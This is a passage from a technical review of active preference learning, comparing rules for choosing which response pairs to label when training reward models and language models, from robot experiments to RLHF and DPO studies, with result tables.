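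They tested this with ten people and a Fetch robot that played a version of mini-golf. Each person gave eight targets different scores, and the robot learned a reward that depended on the speed and angle of its shot. A linear reward is always highest at an extreme speed and angle, so it can't favour a target in the middle. Each method got 15 answers from each person.

| Reward model and questions | Accuracy on new comparisons | Rating of the final shot (1–9) |
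|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, information gain | 0.74 | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 0.62 | 5.1 |
| Linear, information gain | 0.62 | 3.4 |

Well-chosen questions helped the flexible model, but they couldn't make up for a model that couldn't represent what people wanted. Bıyık and colleagues also warn that the comparison with random questions depends on the test trajectories. If most of them are aimless, like most in a random pool, random questions can look as good as chosen ones or better. The method becomes slow with many features, so it doesn't extend to video or text.

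### Disagreement within an ensemble

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained neural reward models for Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors compared clips of one or two seconds, taking three to five seconds per answer and a total of 30 minutes to five hours per task. The experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons as those of Akrour and colleagues, but less than ten times as much human time, because Akrour and colleagues had shown people whole trajectories rather than short clips.

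To estimate uncertainty, they trained several networks, each on a different random sample of the answers. The learner drew many pairs of clips, used every network to predict which clip the person would prefer, and asked about the pairs where the predictions varied most. Suppose three networks give clip A a probability of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of beating clip B, and all three give clip C a probability of 0.5 of beating clip D. The average is 0.5 for both pairs, but the variance is 0.107 for the first and zero for the second. The learner asks about A and B because the networks' predictions differ for that pair. Maximizing information gain would also select this pair.

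Disagreement is only a rough guide, since networks that learn from overlapping data can share a mistake. Christiano and colleagues reported that choosing questions by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks. They thought it would be better to estimate the value of the information, as APRIL does, but left that for later.

One weakness may lie in the clips rather than the selection rule. *DERAIL* (2020), which presents a set of small diagnostic tasks, found that an implementation of Christiano and colleagues' method gave very different results from one run to the next, and conjectured that the cause was a lack of variety in the questions. All the clips come from the policy in training, so once it settles on one way of behaving, the clips look alike and even the best pair may reveal little.

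*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark of walking and manipulation tasks in which simulated teachers imitate human failings. One answers wrongly 10% of the time, another chooses at random more often when two clips are close in quality, and a third gives more weight to the end of each clip. The learning algorithms did fairly well when the labels were correct, but often poorly when the teacher could give wrong answers.

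Lee and colleagues also compared ways of choosing pairs, including uniform random choice, on a simulated four-legged robot. According to *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), choosing by disagreement reliably led to the best policies of the methods in that benchmark. This result is more encouraging than Christiano and colleagues', perhaps partly because Lee and colleagues' learner practises reaching many different states before its first question and so starts with more varied clips.

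### From trajectories to text

With language models, a question usually shows two responses to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on such comparisons, then train the language model (the policy) to write responses that score well.

Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2018) designed an early text system that summarises sets of documents. It is also called APRIL, but is separate from Akrour and colleagues' algorithm. It collects 10 or 100 comparisons between summaries, learns from them to rank the candidates, then uses reinforcement learning to build a summary that ranks highly. The next table shows how well the learned ranking matched the true one after 100 comparisons, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A ranking made without any comparisons scored 0.206.

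| Simulated user | Random pairs | Pairs with a large predicted gap | Most uncertain summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 0.258 | 0.340 | 0.418 |
| Answers at random 30% of the time | 0.212 | 0.271 | 0.330 |
| Often wrong when summaries are close | 0.210 | 0.225 | 0.225 |

Choosing uncertain summaries was clearly best for the first two users but had almost no advantage with the third. That user made fewer mistakes when one summary was much better than the other, which helped the large-gap rule do almost as well. Seven people later preferred the system's summaries to those of an earlier method on all three topics they saw. They judged only the finished summaries, and the training answers came from a simulated user.

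Newer reward models are far larger, so researchers need ways to estimate uncertainty that take less computation. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), Cercola, Capretti and Formentin apply the Laplace approximation to a language model's reward model. Their system draws a plausible set of rewards from the approximate belief, picks the response that scores highest, and then chooses a second response to compare it with. Researchers can also freeze most of the network and train an ensemble of small networks on top.

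*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) measured how well disagreement among five preference models predicted their mistakes, using labels from a synthetic oracle. The ensemble was right 92.0% of the time on the tenth of comparisons with the least disagreement, and 59.4% of the time on the tenth with the most. But that high-disagreement tenth contained only about 17% of all the mistakes. A randomly chosen wrong prediction showed more disagreement than a randomly chosen right one 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

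### Choosing pairs with a large gap in quality

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, present a system that repeats five steps for each batch of prompts:

1. Thirty open-weight language models from 12 families respond to each prompt.
2. An ensemble of small networks on a frozen language model predicts the reward of each response, with a margin of error.
3. A selection rule picks two of the 30 responses.
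4. A judge decides which is better. The judge is a large language model that scores both responses for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they follow instructions.
5. The ensemble learns from all the labels so far.

One study compared existing selection rules with two new ones that look for pairs of responses with a large difference in quality. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response could plausibly beat the other by the most. Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS) draws a plausible set of rewards from an ensemble of reward models and picks the highest-scoring response, then draws another set and picks the lowest-scoring response. Because the draws are random, DRTS tries different pairs.

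An example shows how DeltaUCB differs from InfoMax, an existing rule that picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. Suppose the ensemble predicts rewards of 3 ± 0.5 for response A, 1 ± 1.5 for both B and C, and −3 ± 0.5 for D. Both rules use the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the best-case and worst-case leads into probabilities. DeltaUCB scores each pair by its best-case probability, while InfoMax uses the difference between the two probabilities.

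| Pair | Worst-case to best-case lead of the first response | DeltaUCB score | InfoMax score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 5 to 7 | 0.999 | 0.006 |
| A and B | 0 to 4 | 0.982 | 0.482 |
| B and C | −3 to 3 | 0.953 | 0.905 |

The two rules rank these pairs in opposite orders. DeltaUCB picks A and D, although the ensemble gives A at least a 99.3% chance of winning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judge's answer would give the ensemble almost no new information.

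Melikidze and colleagues then used the labelled pairs to train a new reward model and to fine-tune a language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, which averaged 0.506 on four language-model benchmarks and scored 0.290 on the reward-model benchmark. The researchers treated differences of less than 0.008 and 0.02, respectively, as noise.

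| How they chose pairs | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two likely best responses (double Thompson sampling) | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best and worst of 30, after judging all 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Always a large Qwen model against a small one, with no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

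With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, the new rules produced better language models than random selection or the older active rules did with 60,000. Reward models needed more data, and only matched one trained on the full dataset after about 40,000 chosen pairs.

However, the best language model came from a rule that used no labels. It assumed that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters always writes a better response than one with 0.6 billion. The rule worked well with DPO on common tasks, but it produced the worst reward model in the table, and its results dropped sharply with two other training methods. Random selection did much better with those two methods than with DPO, but only with large datasets.

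The savings are also mainly in labels. The system generates 30 responses to every prompt and uses only two, which makes sense only if judging responses costs more than generating them. Because a language model provided the labels, the experiment doesn't show how many human labels the new rules would save, though people should find pairs with a clear difference easy to judge.

### Choosing near-ties

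In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun reach nearly the opposite conclusion about which pairs to label. Their learner has to predict which response is preferred in every pair in a dataset. A frozen language model turns each response into a list of features, and the learner fits only the weights w, so the reward is again linear but has many more features than the mug robot's. As before, d is the difference in features between the two options, and w·d is the first option's lead in reward.

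Standard designs try to make the estimates of all leads precise. But if the learner estimates a lead of 3 ± 2, it already knows who wins, while an estimate of 0.5 ± 1 leaves the winner open despite the smaller margin of error. Zhao and Jun therefore compare each margin of error with the size of the lead. Let λ be the share of labels that each pair receives. The ideal shares solve

minimise over λ: max_d √(dᵀ H(λ)⁻¹ d) / |w·d|

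where H(λ) measures how much information the labels provide about w. The numerator is proportional to the margin of error for pair d. Margins shrink with the square root of the number of labels, so if every pair had its own separate feature, a lead one-tenth as large would need roughly a hundred times as many labels.

The learner doesn't know w, so it approximates these shares in rounds. After collecting some initial labels, it estimates all the leads, sets aside the pairs with a clear winner, and concentrates on the rest with a stricter threshold. At the end, it collects fresh labels for all the pairs it asked about, because the proof requires a list of questions that doesn't depend on the answers.

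Zhao and Jun prove an upper limit on the number of labels this procedure needs to get every pair right with high probability. The main term in that limit is the square of the minimised ratio above, so the guarantee requires fewer labels for datasets with few near-ties. They also prove a lower limit on the number of labels needed by any strategy that is reliable on all such problems. If no lead exceeds 4, the main term of the upper limit is at most about seven times the lower limit, ignoring logarithmic factors.

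They also offer a simpler rule, which asks about the pair with the largest remaining uncertainty:

remaining uncertainty = margin of error − |estimated lead|

In the earlier example, this is 3 for B and C, 0 for A and B, and −5 for A and D. The rule therefore picks B and C, as InfoMax does, and would never ask about DeltaUCB's choice while other pairs remain open. To see how many labels this can save, suppose there are 100 pairs with no features in common, one with a lead of 0.1 and the rest with a lead of 1. If we ignore constants and logarithms, a rule that evens out the margins of error needs about 100 / 0.1² = 10,000 labels, while the simpler rule needs about 100 + 1 / 0.1² = 200.

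Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on existing human labels from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. Over 50 runs, reward models trained on the comparisons it selected predicted human preferences more accurately than those trained using random selection or four other active methods. Zhao and Jun then used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses to new prompts. Two larger reward models gave the simpler rule's picks higher average scores than those of all five alternatives, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance. A simplified version of the procedure with the guarantee also beat all five, but only on synthetic data.

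### What the labels are for

These results conflict less than they seem to, because a reward model and a policy learn different things from a pair. A reward model needs to know which response is better, so it gains most from an answer it couldn't predict. DPO also uses the pair as an example of what to write and what to avoid. It compares the language model π with its starting version π₀. If y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one, then

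m = log[π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − log[π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)]

loss = −log[1 / (1 + exp(−c·m))]

where c is a positive constant. At the start of training, π equals π₀ and m is zero for every pair. The loss therefore begins at the same value for an obvious pair as for a near-tie, and its slope in m is also the same. A label that a reward model could have predicted with 99% confidence can still teach the policy a lot.

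Pairs of good responses can be poor training examples even when the labels are correct, because DPO lowers the rejected response's probability relative to the preferred one's. Melikidze and colleagues found that double Thompson sampling, which often compared two strong responses, improved the language model less than random selection did. InfoMax improved it even less, although its reward model was at least as good as the one trained on random pairs.

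The trade-off isn't inevitable, since DeltaUCB produced both the best reward model and a much better policy than random selection. Label noise may be part of the reason, since in the 2018 summarisation tests, choosing pairs with large gaps was most competitive when the user often misjudged similar options. Zhao and Jun leave open how a better reward model affects the language model trained with it, and suggest choosing pairs to improve the language model instead.

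### Sharing the labels between a model and an oracle

A language model can also label some pairs itself. In *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), the model answers each question eight times. An answer it gives five times has a consistency of 5/8. The most consistent response becomes the preferred one in a training pair, and the least consistent becomes the rejected one. When the preferred response is consistent enough, the model normally keeps its own label.

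An oracle checks 300 pairs per round. Some are the pairs with the least consistent answers, and the rest are pairs where the model is consistent but the question is unlike those it has already answered correctly, according to the network's internal representation. Checking the second group catches confident mistakes. On the three test sets, 83–87% of the labels CoAct picked from it in the last round were wrong. The model then writes new questions similar to those it got right, and labels its answers to them in the same way.

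Xu and colleagues describe this as cooperation between people and AI, but the oracle in their experiments was GPT-5 with access to the correct answers. They tested the method on mathematics and science questions, where a preference amounts to saying which answer is correct. The table shows percentage accuracy after four rounds.

| Model and test | Random pairs | Best of three older active rules | CoAct |
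|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 34.6 | 39.4 | 43.6 |
| Llama3-8B, MATH (competition problems) | 12.1 | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Llama3-8B, WebInstruct (physics) | 9.6 | 14.9 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 70.9 | 70.5 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, WebInstruct | 44.1 | 52.5 | 54.0 |

CoAct always finished first, but some of its leads were small. Random selection beat all three older rules on MATH with Qwen. In the first two rounds on MATH with Llama, CoAct did worse than random selection, probably because the model was too weak to label its own answers reliably.

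CoAct also trains on extra pairs that the other methods don't use, so testing it without its own labels and new questions is a fairer comparison of how it chooses pairs. With Llama, this version scored 36.4 on GSM8K (1.8 points ahead of random selection), 12.0 on MATH (level with random selection) and 13.5 on WebInstruct (3.9 points ahead). Most of CoAct's lead on GSM8K therefore came from the extra training data.

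### When random pairs do as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues) tested active selection during DPO training with four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The model in training generated all the candidate responses. The active rule chose the prompts for which the model's output was most uncertain, then the response pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. Reward models or versions of GPT-5 provided the labels.

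The next table gives some of the results for training models to be harmless, averaged over three runs. The win rate is how often the judge preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's. The last column is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on general benchmarks.

| Model and judge | Win rate: random / active | Benchmark change: random / active |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-5-mini | 0.855 / 0.785 | +0.06 / +1.18 |
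| Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 0.851 / 0.664 | +0.48 / +0.71 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Skywork reward model | 0.609 / 0.615 | +1.18 / +0.29 |
| Gemma-2B, Beaver reward model | 0.549 / 0.759 | −9.55 / +0.06 |

With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection won more often, while active selection helped general ability slightly more. With the Skywork reward model, the two methods' win rates did not differ meaningfully.

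Active selection helped most in the last row, where some runs with random pairs collapsed. In one such collapse, Gemma-2B ended up giving empty responses to all 16 test prompts, but the reward model still estimated its win rate at above 0.70. Active selection avoided these collapses, but its higher average win rate is weak evidence of an advantage because the three runs varied so much.

Each round of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection. That is a long delay when a model labels the pairs within seconds. It would matter less if people had to read and compare every pair, but the win rates give little reason to expect that active selection would save them work.

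DeltaUCB and the active rule in this study both favor pairs with large predicted gaps, but only DeltaUCB clearly beat random selection. The candidates may explain the difference. Melikidze and colleagues chose from 30 models of very different quality, so a random pair often missed the large gaps available. Oh and colleagues chose among responses from a single model, and they suggest that almost any pair was useful for training it. This explanation is untested, because neither study tried its rule on the other's kind of candidates.
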